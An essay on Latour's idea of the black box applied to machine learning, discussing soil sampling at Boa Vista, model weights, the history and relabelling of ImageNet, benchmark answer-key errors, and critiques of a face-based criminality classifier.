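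Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, answered an earlier version of the article. He argues that sociologists who refuse to explain a machine's success by its efficiency are adopting a method, which does not commit them to finding all machines equally acceptable. In his view, weaker groups don't need a philosopher to tell them what is wrong. They usually know their own interests well but lack the practical means to defend them. Aibar also denies that democratic control has to come at the design stage, since black boxes "can always be opened again, provided that enough work is done".

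That last condition gives Winner much of what he wants. The people whom designers left out are often those least able to do the work, as Latour's sceptic found in the endorphin laboratory. Aibar recognises that groups differ greatly in power and resources, and says any attempt at more democratic control must deal with these differences first. He also agrees that his colleagues had so far shown too little explicit concern with politics.

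Brey judges that Winner's criticisms were mostly accurate when he made them, but that most concern the narrow scope of the studies rather than a flaw in their method. Later work widened the scope. Latour and Madeleine Akrich examined the "script" of an object, meaning the expectations about its users that designers build into it. A script can reveal whom the designers failed to expect. Introna's article goes further, since both of his cases are about people who lose out. Brey found no convincing evidence that such studies help those people, and he cites examples collected by Sheila Jasanoff in which powerful parties used the studies to promote their own interests. An account of how someone put a technology together is useful to anyone who wants to change it, including people who are already powerful.

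Latour disputed Winner's 1980 argument that the planner Robert Moses built the bridges over New York's parkways too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from the beaches. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, concluded that the story is false. Latour (2004), in *Which politics for which artifacts?*, a column for the architecture magazine *Domus*, accepts that the bridges are low and that Moses meant to keep trucks out, but calls the racial explanation "pure ideology". He argues more broadly that designers have too little control over what they make for anyone to infer their intentions from the result.

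Latour illustrates this with his own apartment building in Paris. The architects gave it a wide staircase for the owners and a steep, narrow one for the servants. The servants are gone and students now rent their rooms. The students climb six storeys by the back stairs while the owners take the lift, although no architect planned to discriminate against students.

This is a good argument about intentions, but it does little to answer Winner on consequences. A bridge too low for buses shuts out people who travel by bus, whatever the planner intended. The staircase supports Winner's worry about irreversibility. Its history is well known, but Latour says that undoing it would mean destroying the building stone by stone. He concludes that artefacts need political representation, in an assembly of everyone with a stake in them, but admits that we do not yet know how to bring such an assembly together.

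### What unfolding can recover

Pranz objects that writers on folding had paid no attention to how people fold paper, and he offers origami as a way to improve Latour's metaphor.

An origami figure starts as a single uncut square. Each fold leaves a crease that points either up, as a mountain, or down, as a valley. When the folder unfolds the figure, the whole square is still there, covered in creases. The physicist and origami artist Robert Lang has designed a tarantula that unfolds this way. Experienced folders can often work out a figure from its crease pattern alone, so the pattern is both a record of the figure and a plan for remaking it.

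By comparison, Pranz finds the folds in actor-network theory "neutral and static". Latour says that a hammer folds together a forest and a mine, but he has no vocabulary for different kinds of fold or their effects on the material. A crease shows how to fold the paper, whereas a line between two points in a network may show only that they are connected. Pranz mentions a study of Twitter data in which some connections came from automated scripts and others from a deliberate communication strategy, a difference that would be hidden in a diagram that used the same line for both.

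Paper is an unusually favourable material for Pranz's comparison, though he does not press the point. Folding removes nothing from the sheet, so unfolding can recover all of it, and the creases show where the folds were. Making a hammer, by contrast, involved melting ore and cutting up oak, and the finished tool has no marks that trace it back to the Ardennes. Even with paper, the creases do not show who folded the sheet or why. They also never disappear, so an unfolded square is not the same as a new one. In that respect origami supports Introna, who wanted openness without a return to the beginning.

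Pranz's own demonstration shows the limits. The geographer Peter Gould had mapped the spread of AIDS so that cities far apart on the ground could appear as neighbours. Pranz imitates the effect with a sheet of paper. He folds away the part between three points so that they meet, then opens the sheet and watches the hidden part turn and reappear. The model makes it easy to see how distant points can become close, but Pranz acknowledges that it cannot show what Gould's algorithm did to the map.

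## Does a machine learning model fit Latour's account?

Venturini (2023), a former collaborator of Latour's, went through his publications for *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* and found only one paper on the subject, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. In it Latour says he doesn't understand the fuss. An earth-moving machine shifts far more soil than a person with a shovel, and he sees no reason to think such machines are escaping us. In 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, Latour had objected to the description "man against machine". He saw Kasparov, the world chess association and centuries of playing tradition facing the stored games of the past and the millions of hours that IBM's programmers had put in.

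For Latour, therefore, a chess computer is a large assembly that people count as one thing. The pneumonia software in the imaginary hospital is another. People treat the archive, the radiologists, the developer and the threshold as "the AI" until a run of bad flags makes them look at the parts separately. At this level the seven steps fit machine learning about as well as they fit a windmill, but it is less clear that they fit the trained model itself.

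### Three boxes in place of one

Jarke and Heuer have made the most direct attempt to apply Latour's and Introna's ideas to machine learning. They treat the black box as a way of inquiring rather than a thing researchers find in the world. In their view, anyone who sets out to "open the black box" has to choose what to explain and what belongs in the explanation. They find three versions of this choice in the research literature.

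Some researchers want to open the data. Workers and students often don't know that companies collect the digital traces they leave. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale compares their position to standing on the wrong side of a one-way mirror. Developers can also know little about their data when they download a ready-made collection such as ImageNet and take it as given.

Other researchers study algorithms and trained models by following the decisions a developer makes between the data and the prediction. One such decision, mentioned by Jarke and Heuer, is how to turn a text into numbers. A developer can count its words, give unusual words more weight, or count groups of neighbouring words. If the developer counts only single words, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" become identical, and no learning algorithm can tell them apart. A good test score may hide such problems, as it probably did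 for a classifier that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces.

A third group studies how organisations use predictions in practice. Even when a model is simple and its data openly documented, like the one Austria's employment service used, outsiders may not be able to tell how it affects staff decisions.

The division is useful because each version calls for different evidence. A researcher could learn how case workers treat a score by spending a month in an employment office, but would need other evidence, such as labelling instructions, to learn how the data was labelled. But Jarke and Heuer go too far in saying that the older method of reading a program's code is not useful for machine learning. The code contains the decision to count single words and the formula for the penalty, even though it does not contain the learned rules.

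### Prayer on a Portuguese ship

Jarke and Heuer's second point is that whoever opens a black box also decides what counts as part of it. They take this from a reply to John Law's study of Portuguese navigation. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis (1999) asked where the religious objects, worship and prayers that would have been part of any Portuguese voyage at the time were in Law's account. In their view, Law had found the connections that a modern social theorist recognises as relevant, and a fifteenth-century mariner might have described quite different ones. Bloomfield and Vurdubakis call whatever falls outside such an account "monstrous", meaning that an established way of knowing has to reject or contain it.

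Whether the omission matters depends on the question. A believer and an unbeliever get the same latitude from the height of the sun, so an explanation of how the ship found its position can leave out prayer, though perhaps an explanation of why the crew dared to sail out of sight of land can't. Jarke and Heuer offer no rule for telling a harmless omission from a serious one. A reasonable rule would be to restore what was left out and see whether the answer changes.

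Their own example passes this test, because including the climate in the black box changes the answer to what a language model costs. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues discussed environmental harm in their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan, who will suffer disproportionately from climate change, to bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

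According to the paper's acknowledgements, their employer required some of the original authors to remove their names. Jarke and Heuer conclude that the paper's connections were monstrous in the eyes of Google. "Monstrous" is too broad a word here because it covers both a scholar who forgets about prayer, without suppressing anything, and an employer that objects to a paper knowing what is in it. A wider range of questions would help the scholar, but the employees needed protection.

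### Soil from Boa Vista

A further question is whether anyone can trace a model's output back to the thing it is about. Latour set a standard for this in *Circulating Reference* (Latour, 1999), the second chapter of *Pandora's Hope*. In October 1991 he joined a botanist, a geographer and two soil scientists at the edge of the Amazon forest near Boa Vista, in northern Brazil. The scientists wanted to know whether the forest was advancing on the savanna or retreating from it.

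The botanist, Edileusa Setta-Silva, thought the forest was advancing. She had found a few trees of a savanna species ten metres inside it, where such trees tend to die for lack of light. Armand Chauvel, one of the soil scientists, was inclined to think the forest was retreating. It stood on clay and the savanna on sand, and according to soil science, clay soils degrade into sandy ones and never the reverse.

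To settle the matter, the team turned the ground into a diagram:

1. Setta-Silva had already divided the site into squares by nailing numbered tags to the trees. The others added distances, which they measured with a device that unrolls cotton thread and counts the metres.
2. They dug holes, took soil at fixed depths, and wrote the number of the hole and the depth on each plastic bag. The geographer, Heloísa Filizola, entered everything in a notebook.
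3. They put lumps of soil into small cardboard cubes in a drawer, with a row for each hole and a column for each depth, so that a week's digging was visible at a glance.
4. René Boulet, the other soil scientist, matched each lump to a shade in the Munsell colour book, a standard set of numbered colours, and read off a code such as 10YR 3/2.
5. They drew the results on graph paper and wrote a report around the drawing.

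The diagram showed more clay than expected in a strip about twenty metres wide on the savanna side of the border. It looked as if the forest were changing the soil in a way that would let it spread. The team suspected that earthworms were the cause and asked for money to come back.

Every step discards most of what the previous one contained. The colour code doesn't record a lump's weight or texture, but it can go into a table and be compared with codes from anywhere in the world. Latour calls the loss "reduction" and the gain "amplification". He adds a condition: "An essential property of this chain is that it must remain reversible." A reader who doubts the diagram must be able to trace it back to the notebook, then to the bag, then to the hole. If the jeep carrying the samples had crashed and scattered them, Latour says, the team would have had to repeat the whole expedition.

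"Reversible" means that the records lead back to a particular lump of soil, or at least to the place it came from. It doesn't require that anyone can rebuild the soil from the code, since countless lumps share the code 10YR 3/2. The soil scientists even threw some of their evidence away. To judge texture, they spat on a pinch of soil, kneaded it, argued about whether it was sandy clay or clayey sand, dictated a phrase to Filizola and discarded the soil. Anyone who disagreed could still go back to the hole.

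The team could also check each stage against the next. The pages of Boulet's colour book had small holes beside the shades, so he could hold a lump of soil behind the page and see whether it matched a shade. He told Latour he had no use for a Japanese edition without holes.

### The same test on an image classifier

Venturini doubts that generative AI, which produces text and images, can meet this standard. He calls it a "computational blender" and argues that networks which learn from examples became effective by sacrificing transparency. They also encourage what Latour called "double click", the mistaken belief that knowledge comes instantly and without effort.

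That standard is for science, though, and Venturini explains that Latour judged technology by whether it gets something done. A chatbot doesn't need a chain of reference to write a limerick, but software that flags pneumonia produces a claim about someone's lungs, so it is fair to ask what connects the claim to the lungs. We can put the imaginary hospital's classifier through the same test as the soil. Suppose each original X-ray has five million pixels.

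| Step | What the step loses | What can lead back |
|---|---|---|
| Chest to X-ray | Depth, because the whole chest falls on one flat image | Patient number, date and scanner |
| X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels | About 99 of every 100 brightness values | The name of the original file |
| X-ray to label | The radiologists' doubts and disagreements | Each radiologist's separate verdict |
| Images and labels to weights | What each image contributed | A full training log, or a repeat of the training |
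| New X-ray to a score of 0.87 | Nearly everything about the X-ray | The stored X-ray and the model's version |
| Score to flag | How far the score was above 0.5 | The stored score |

The first step, from scene to image, is already a chain of transformations. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a study of computer vision laboratories, describes a slide that one researcher uses to teach beginners how an ordinary camera makes an image. Light passes through a lens and a shutter to a sensor, which produces voltages, and the camera converts these into digital values and finally into pixels. An X-ray machine does something comparable. The hospital can follow its records back to the patient, but the pneumonia may have cleared up by then, which makes the original condition harder to revisit than the hole at Boa Vista.

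Most of the other steps resemble the colour code in that they lose a great deal, but a record that is easy to keep makes up for it. If two of three radiologists see pneumonia, the majority label is 1, just as it is when all three do. A spreadsheet that holds only the majority label cannot distinguish the two cases, but three more columns, one for each radiologist's label, would preserve the difference.

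Training is different. The algorithm usually works through the images in small batches, and in the simplest version it changes each weight *w* after each batch by this rule:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × average of ∂*L*/∂*w* over the batch

Here *L* is the penalty for a single image, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the penalty changes with the weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. With 8,000 training images in batches of 32, one pass through the data makes 250 updates, and twenty passes make 5,000. The final weight is the starting value minus the sum of 5,000 steps, and nobody can recover the steps from the sum. Each step also depends on the values of all the weights at that moment, so an X-ray has no fixed contribution that someone could look up, and it would have changed the weights differently if it had come up earlier.

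The developer could still keep a log of the weights after every update. If the model has five million weights of four bytes each, one copy takes up 20 megabytes, and the full log would come to 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. With this log and the order of the images, the developer could identify which 32 X-rays changed any given weight at any update, and by how much. The developer can therefore follow the chain for this classifier, though such a log would be far too big to be practical for a large language model.

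But the developer could not check the stages against each other, as Boulet did when he held a lump of soil behind the page and saw that 10YR 3/2 was right. Nobody can tell by looking at 32 X-rays whether a weight should be 0.0183 or 0.0184. Instead, the developer usually measures how well the whole model does on the test images. So Venturini's doubt is justified, but mainly by the step from X-rays to weights. A hospital that adapts another organisation's model may also find that the records of the earlier training are missing or unavailable to it.

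### Can a box be white if nobody can follow it?

Some engineers reject the black-box label. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) propose a way to certify machine learning systems on behalf of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, and the Johannes Kepler University in Linz. They argue that trained models are "in fact white boxes" to their developers, because a developer can trace every calculation down to the last bit. Someone who could not see inside a model would have to try every possible input to be sure how it behaves. For the hospital's small images, with 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has more than 120,000 digits.

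Winter and colleagues concede that users without access to the model face a black box. They also concede that even someone with access may find it impossible to understand the process as a whole, and that being able to reproduce a calculation doesn't make it interpretable. To train exactly the same network again, a developer would have to fix the random seeds (the numbers that determine a computer's "random" choices) and control how the machine rounds. The certification procedure requires a correct and clearly implemented training method that leads to models with a minimum level of performance, but it doesn't require that the same network can be trained again exactly. It covers only low-risk systems that learn from labelled examples.

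After these concessions, "white box" means that someone who has the file can read the numbers and redo the arithmetic. This is useful when a patient disputes a flag, because the hospital can run the same image through the same model and see whether it gets 0.87 again, which the engineers with the sealed bomb-sight could not have done. But the phrase also suggests that the numbers can be understood. Anyone can read the code 10YR 3/2, but they need the Munsell book to know which brown it stands for. No such book exists for the weights of a network, although interpretability researchers are trying to write parts of one. TÜV Austria also has a commercial reason to prefer "white", since its own paper holds that nobody could certify a real black box.

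### Algorithms in the making

Developers rarely try to read the weights one by one. The sociologist Florian Jaton began observing an image-processing laboratory in October 2013 and soon joined one of its projects. *Politicizing algorithms by other means* (Jaton and Vinck, 2022) includes extracts from his diary.

The team wanted an algorithm that could pick out the parts of a photograph that people find most striking. They first needed a ground truth, a set of images paired with the right answers. No existing set suited the purpose, so they collected 800 photographs from the web and paid nearly 300 online workers to mark them, on a budget of about 1,000 euros. One researcher wrote a program to detect bots among the workers. Jaton and a doctoral student then spent a month turning the marks into target images by hand.

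By the end of March 2014 the algorithm consisted of five files of code and outperformed its published rivals. Nobody in the team was surprised, because they had built it for the same ground truth they used in the comparison. In June the conference rejected their paper because of this overlap. The reviewers only had to ask what the team had tested the algorithms on, and they found no fault with the mathematics. Their task was much easier than what Latour's sceptic attempted in the endorphin laboratory.

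Jaton and Vinck argue that the textbook definition of an algorithm, a method that turns inputs into outputs to solve a problem, hides where the problem came from. In this case, the 800 photographs and their targets defined the problem. If the paper had been accepted, later researchers who wanted to beat the algorithm would have had to use the same ground truth, making it an obligatory passage point in Latour's sense. This part of machine learning fits Latour's account closely, because a ground truth has makers, a budget and a date, and a critic can ask about each.

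In newer work, it can be harder to trace a model back to what it represents. Engdahl spent a month in a leading North American laboratory that works on three-dimensional vision, where one project predicts how a dancer will move next. The researchers gather online videos of couples dancing, use software to estimate each body's position in three dimensions, translate the movements into a numbered vocabulary, and train a model to predict the next number. Nobody measured the dancers' positions, and the researchers call their estimates a "pseudo ground truth". Anyone who traces a prediction back will reach the output of other software before reaching a dancer.

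The researchers in Engdahl's study described a trained model's contents as "just values". They found out what a model was doing by watching curves on a screen during training, removing components to see what changed, and looking at the results together. When one model turned a single building into two, they discussed whether the data or the design was the cause. At another meeting, someone asked whether an S-shaped movement in an animation came from the training data or the model had learned to generate it. The presenter reported writing it in by hand, without checking whether the training data contained it. One researcher said that some experiments clarify how the black box behaves "but not necessarily why it works".

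Engdahl does not find this exceptional, since chemists and sociologists have also long studied things they can only partly access. That is a fair description of a laboratory, where researchers can change a component and run the experiment again, but a patient who gets a doubtful flag from a model cannot do this.

### One-way or two-way?

In the laboratory, models rarely stay closed. *Science in Action* contrasted science in the making with ready-made science, and *Squeezing Data Science into Latour's Blackbox* (2019) argues that data science technologies do not appear to move only from the first to the second. The paper asks whether this is due to the present state of the technology or to the theoretical limits of the field.

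Latour's account allows for two-way movement, so such movement alone is not an objection to it. He let doubters go back upstream to Schally's laboratory, and he later put the word "reversible" into the name of the process. Its frequency in machine learning is more unusual. Guillemin challenged Schally's structure eleven years after its publication, while the researchers Engdahl studied save copies of a model throughout its training so that they can return to an earlier one if the training goes wrong. Engdahl also follows scientists who use models that others have finished training as raw material, reworking them for local use.

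However, a model can go back into the making without anyone looking inside it. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the developer continues training on 2,000 fresh X-rays. Almost every weight will change, yet nobody has to ask how the radiologists defined a borderline case or why the threshold is 0.5. The overhead projector's repairers had to look at the parts before they could replace one, whereas a developer can change a whole model without examining any earlier decision about it. Frequent retraining is therefore poor evidence that people are keeping a system open in Latour and Introna's sense.

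### Parts that nobody gave a job

A projector and a trained network differ most when someone looks inside. The projector's designer included a bulb to give light and a lens to focus it. The repairers know this before they lift the cover, so they can tell which part has failed and fit another that does the same job.

As with the projector, people chose many parts of a machine learning system, such as the size of the images, the number of layers, the penalty and the threshold, and could say what each was for. But nobody chose the weights that training produced. Engdahl, drawing on Jaton, calls this "delegated construction", in which researchers arrange the conditions under which a model learns instead of programming its behaviour directly. A technician cannot replace a faulty weight with a spare because there is no specification for what that weight should be.

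Weights can still take on recognisable functions during training. Winter and colleagues note that the first layer of an image network typically learns to detect edges and corners, while later layers respond to patterns such as a dog's eye or a car's wheel. Researchers discovered these functions by studying trained networks. The nearest equivalent in Latour's books is probably the strip of guinea pig gut in the endorphin laboratory. Nobody designed the gut either, and physiologists had to experiment to find out what it responds to.

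The projector's manufacturer can supply a list of parts with the purpose of each. The hospital's developer can print a complete list of the model's weights, but without a description of what they do.

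## What does reopening a dataset reveal?

Most datasets, unlike a list of weights, contain things that people can judge. Anyone can compare a photograph with its label, or a test question with its official answer. But few people do this once a dataset has become routine. ImageNet, the best-known dataset in computer vision, was about ten years old before its makers reviewed all the labels it uses for people. Researchers in Prague have since found mistakes in about one in eight of the labels that the field uses to score image models.

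### How ImageNet became a standard

The categories in ImageNet come from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. It groups words that share a meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li came across WordNet after she joined Princeton in 2007. Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist there, had wanted to attach one picture to every word, but the task was too big. Li took over the project's name and set out to collect many pictures for every noun. Senior colleagues advised her against it, and reviewers turned down her applications for federal funding.

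Li and her students ran WordNet's nouns through several search engines and downloaded the results. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so Li hired people to check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a category with its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained it (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Fairer Datasets*). A picture entered the dataset once enough workers had agreed. Denton and colleagues (2021) put the workforce at 49,000 people in 167 countries. The version Li's team released in autumn 2011 had more than 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

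People who download ImageNet get the answers of the workers who checked its images, but not the question those workers were asked. Suppose a search for "pier" returned a photograph of a harbour. The worker had to say only whether it contained a pier, and was told to ignore everything else in the scene. The finished dataset labels the photograph "pier", as if someone had looked at the whole picture and chosen the best word for it. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that an image's label typically comes from the search query that found it, and often doesn't match the most prominent object.

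At first hardly anyone used ImageNet, which Li's team presented on a poster at a conference in Miami Beach. In 2010 the team started an annual contest to classify images into 1,000 of its categories. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) reports that the leading programs of 2011 failed on about 25 per cent of the images, even with five guesses per image. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, reduced the figure to 16 per cent, and researchers who had lost interest in neural networks returned to them.

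From then on, nearly every paper on a new image model included an ImageNet score. Communications of the ACM describes a survey of five years of machine learning papers in which eight datasets, including ImageNet, appeared more than 500 times each, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. Major software packages made it easy to test a model on ImageNet without knowing about the search engines or the 49,000 workers, so the whole assembly had become, in Latour's terms, a single point.

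### The labels for people

In 2019 the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen put ImageNet Roulette online. Visitors uploaded photographs of themselves, and a model trained on ImageNet data labelled each person. It labelled Julia Carrie Wong, a journalist at the *Guardian*, with an ethnic slur. In their essay *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen ask what is at stake when AI systems use labels to sort people by race, gender or personality.

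The slur came from a part of ImageNet that most researchers never used. The contest's 1,000 categories include only three kinds of person (scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players), but the full dataset had 2,832. WordNet lists insults for the same reason a dictionary does, and the harm came from using its entries to label photographs of real people. While building ImageNet in 2009, Li's team had removed the words marked as offensive in WordNet, but not all offensive words are marked.

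Yang and colleagues, including Li, re-examined the person categories. Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories that were offensive, or that might offend if applied wrongly, such as religions and sexual orientations. Of the other 1,239, the team recommended keeping only the 158 that people can recognise by sight, which ruled out categories such as philanthropist. The team could still remove a category and its pictures together after ten years because ImageNet grouped its images by WordNet category. The revised version came out in 2021 with about a million fewer images.

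Luccioni and Crawford found that the method had missed 25,593 images from the deleted categories, which were still in the dataset under other labels. Some pictures once labelled "cover girl" are now labelled "G-string". The two also object to surviving categories such as "friend" and "stranger", because a picture of one person doesn't show how that person is related to anyone else. Crawford was one of the original critics, and she and Luccioni conclude that labelling people's identity from images is wrong in itself. Their conclusion seems right for "stranger" but too strict for "scuba diver", which describes what a person is wearing and doing.

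The revision may also have changed little in practice. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 image models in a popular software library and found only one that used the revised version, although developers had trained 20 of them since its release.

Some information was missing from the start. Nobody had asked the people in the photographs for their consent, and the original article does not name the search engines. Luccioni and Crawford also could not find out how many commercial systems had been trained on the deleted categories.

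### Mistakes in the answer key

The 1,000 contest categories mostly name animals and objects, and few people find them offensive. Researchers still had reason to recheck the official labels, because the best models now match them on about nine images in ten, and a small share of wrong labels can decide which model comes first.

Volkov and colleagues, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, relabelled all 50,000 images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing. They trained seven annotators, grouped related categories for them, and showed them suggestions from image models. The annotators drew a box around each object that a viewer would notice at once. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

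One picture labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake that most people could not tell from the viper. The team confirmed this by searching the web for the photograph, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Like the soil scientists at Boa Vista, they could go back to where the sample came from, but only because they could find the photograph outside the dataset.

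The new labels raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, from 72.5 to 77.6 per cent. The score of EVA-02, an image model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose by only 0.05 points, to 91.4 per cent. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from a more generous scoring rule, which accepts the name of any labelled object in the picture. But the same rule applied to EVA-02, so the difference suggests that models trained on ImageNet had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes. Of the ten models compared, the top two and bottom three kept their ranks, and the five in between all changed rank.

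Whether a label counts as wrong depends partly on the labelling rules. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the Prague labels with a relabelling from 2020 and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images. The Prague team also changed its own rules as it worked. The annotators tried to label every visible object until the team realised that the result depended on how hard each person looked. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun. The new labels therefore rest on a second set of decisions, but critics can see most of these in the team's published guidelines. The team didn't check the training images.

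Guo's own experiment concerns harder tests. When models do too well on a benchmark, researchers often build a new one from the images that models still get wrong. But a model also "fails" when it is right and the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the validation set and looked at the 1,892 images that all of them failed. Among those that the annotators could decide, 61 per cent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 per cent in the whole set. The relation between the two figures is:

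*θ* = *πc* / *f*

Here *θ* is the share of wrong labels among the images that get through the filter, and *π* is their share in the whole set. *f* is the fraction of all images that get through, and *c* is the fraction of wrongly labelled images that do. With *θ* at 61 per cent, *π* at 11.1 per cent and *f* at 3.8 per cent, *c* is about 21 per cent. By the same arithmetic, fewer than 2 per cent of the correctly labelled images get through, so the filter, which is meant to find difficult images, is more than ten times as likely to select a wrongly labelled image as a correctly labelled one.

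Careful checking by people can prevent this. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model could not classify in any of 324 crops, and 32 per cent of those from ImageNet have no correct label. For ImageNet-A, by contrast, people picked out clear pictures of single objects after the filtering, and Guo estimates that only 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Even in ImageNet-Hard, correcting the labels changed the best model's accuracy by one point and moved the leading models at most two places in the ranking.

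### Answer keys for language models

Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that hardly anyone revisits a language model benchmark's answer key after its release, and that later benchmarks copy it. Auditors now often look for errors by checking questions where many strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Land and Bikel make this more precise with a statistical method from educational testing, which uses the pattern of answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. They applied it to answers from 114 models, and 95 per cent of the 200 questions it ranked as most suspicious had wrong answers in the key.

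In a preprint of December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance checked MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to twelve models and found that 63 of the 69 disputed questions had wrong answer keys. Those 63 are about 1 per cent of all the questions they checked, but the true share may be higher, because a wrong key causes no dispute if the models make the same mistake.

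Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from experts, needed more correction. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised it, which raised the scores of eight models by 7 to 10 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 47 per cent on the physics part of the original exam, which made physics seem still largely beyond AI. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, presents an audit by Yale physicists, who re-graded leading physics benchmarks and concluded that models' scores were close to the maximum.

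Correcting a dataset can raise scores without changing which model people choose, because an error that hurts every model equally doesn't affect their order. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes a check of 612 medical questions by Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic. Most were questions on which other models had disagreed or all failed, but 60 were ones that every model had solved. Claude had to choose its own answer before judging the answer key, and a second reviewer had instructions to defend the key. Of Claude's 136 objections, 125 survived. When the questions with surviving objections were removed, every model gained two to three points, and the order of the twelve models barely changed. The design is sensible, but if many models share the same wrong answer, the check could still mistake a correct key for an error.

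The rankings changed much more in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction. Some of one system's answers that had been marked right were marked wrong after the corrections, which an audit limited to the models' failures would have missed. *BenchMarker* (2026) found smaller shifts, of up to two places among ten models, after removing badly written multiple-choice questions.

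Wrong labels in the training data matter too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies the task of deciding which meaning of a word, such as "bank", a sentence uses. Correcting the test labels raised the scores of frontier language models by ten points, but barely raised those of older systems, which had been stuck at around 80 per cent for a decade, by one. The researchers then had a frontier model relabel the training examples, and retrained three of the older systems without changing anything else. Their scores rose by several points on test sets that the relabelling had not touched, so the old training labels had been part of the problem, even though the systems' design had seemed the obvious cause.

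Auditors can't fix every question they find fault with. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) identifies an assignment in Terminal-Bench 2, a test for AI agents, whose scoring program accepted only results that covered 28 tasks, a condition missing from the instructions. An auditor can find this mismatch by comparing the program with the instructions. But when an exam question is ambiguous and the answer key gives only a letter, the auditor may have to ask the question's writer what was meant, or guess.

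### What the face classifier had learned

In November 2016 the engineers Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang posted a paper claiming that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. A retrained version of AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet contest, sorted the photographs with 89.51 per cent accuracy, compared with the 61 per cent it would have scored by labelling every man "not a criminal".

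The usual checks supported the result. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the paper with a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang had divided the photographs into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. Given one criminal and one other man picked at random, the network would score the criminal higher about 95 times in 100. They also trained it again with randomly assigned labels. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had not just memorised its examples.

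None of these checks could detect a problem with the origin of the photographs. All 730 pictures of criminals came from the police, 330 of them from published notices about wanted suspects. Wu and Zhang collected the 1,126 pictures of non-criminals from the web, mostly from the sites of organisations such as estate agents and law firms. The source of a photograph therefore predicted its label perfectly in all ten parts. A network that learned to recognise police photographs would get the same score as one that learned to recognise criminals. Random labels can't distinguish these two networks, because randomising the labels removes their link to the source as well as any link to the face. The imaginary hospital would have the same problem if all its pneumonia cases came from one scanner and all its healthy patients from another.

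The biologist Carl Bergstrom and the data scientist Jevin West looked into the claim because it revived the discredited nineteenth-century theory that criminals have recognisable faces, not because anything had broken down. In *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for their Calling Bullshit course on misleading uses of data, they examined the description of the photographs rather than the algorithm. People usually choose a flattering picture for a company website, while the police have no reason to choose one.

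Bergstrom and West then turned to the facial differences that Wu and Zhang had reported. The angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was 19.6 per cent smaller in criminals, and the upper lip was 23.4 per cent more curved. A smile widens that angle and straightens the lip. In the paper's six sample photographs, the three criminals frown and the three other men smile faintly. Bergstrom and West concluded that the network was detecting which set a photograph came from, largely by whether the person was smiling. Smiling doesn't explain a third difference, that criminals' eyes were slightly closer together. But the objection about sources requires only that the two sets differ consistently in some way, which need not be a smile.

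Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese colleagues saw relaxed faces where Western critics saw smiles. This is a significant concession, because how relaxed a man looks may also depend on who is taking his picture and why. They had tried to hide differences between cameras by adding visual noise, which reduced the network's accuracy to 77 per cent, but noise does not remove an expression. They also admitted that treating a court conviction as the truth about a person had been "a serious oversight". Even if their results were correct, they calculated, a man whom the software flagged would have only a 4.39 per cent chance of being a criminal, because criminals are so rare in the population.

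Bergstrom and West needed no special equipment, but they could not prove their explanation. The paper they examined shows only six of the photographs, and a city police department had supplied 400 of the others under a confidentiality agreement. Without the unpublished photographs, nobody outside the project could sort the faces by expression and test whether the network still distinguished criminals from non-criminals.

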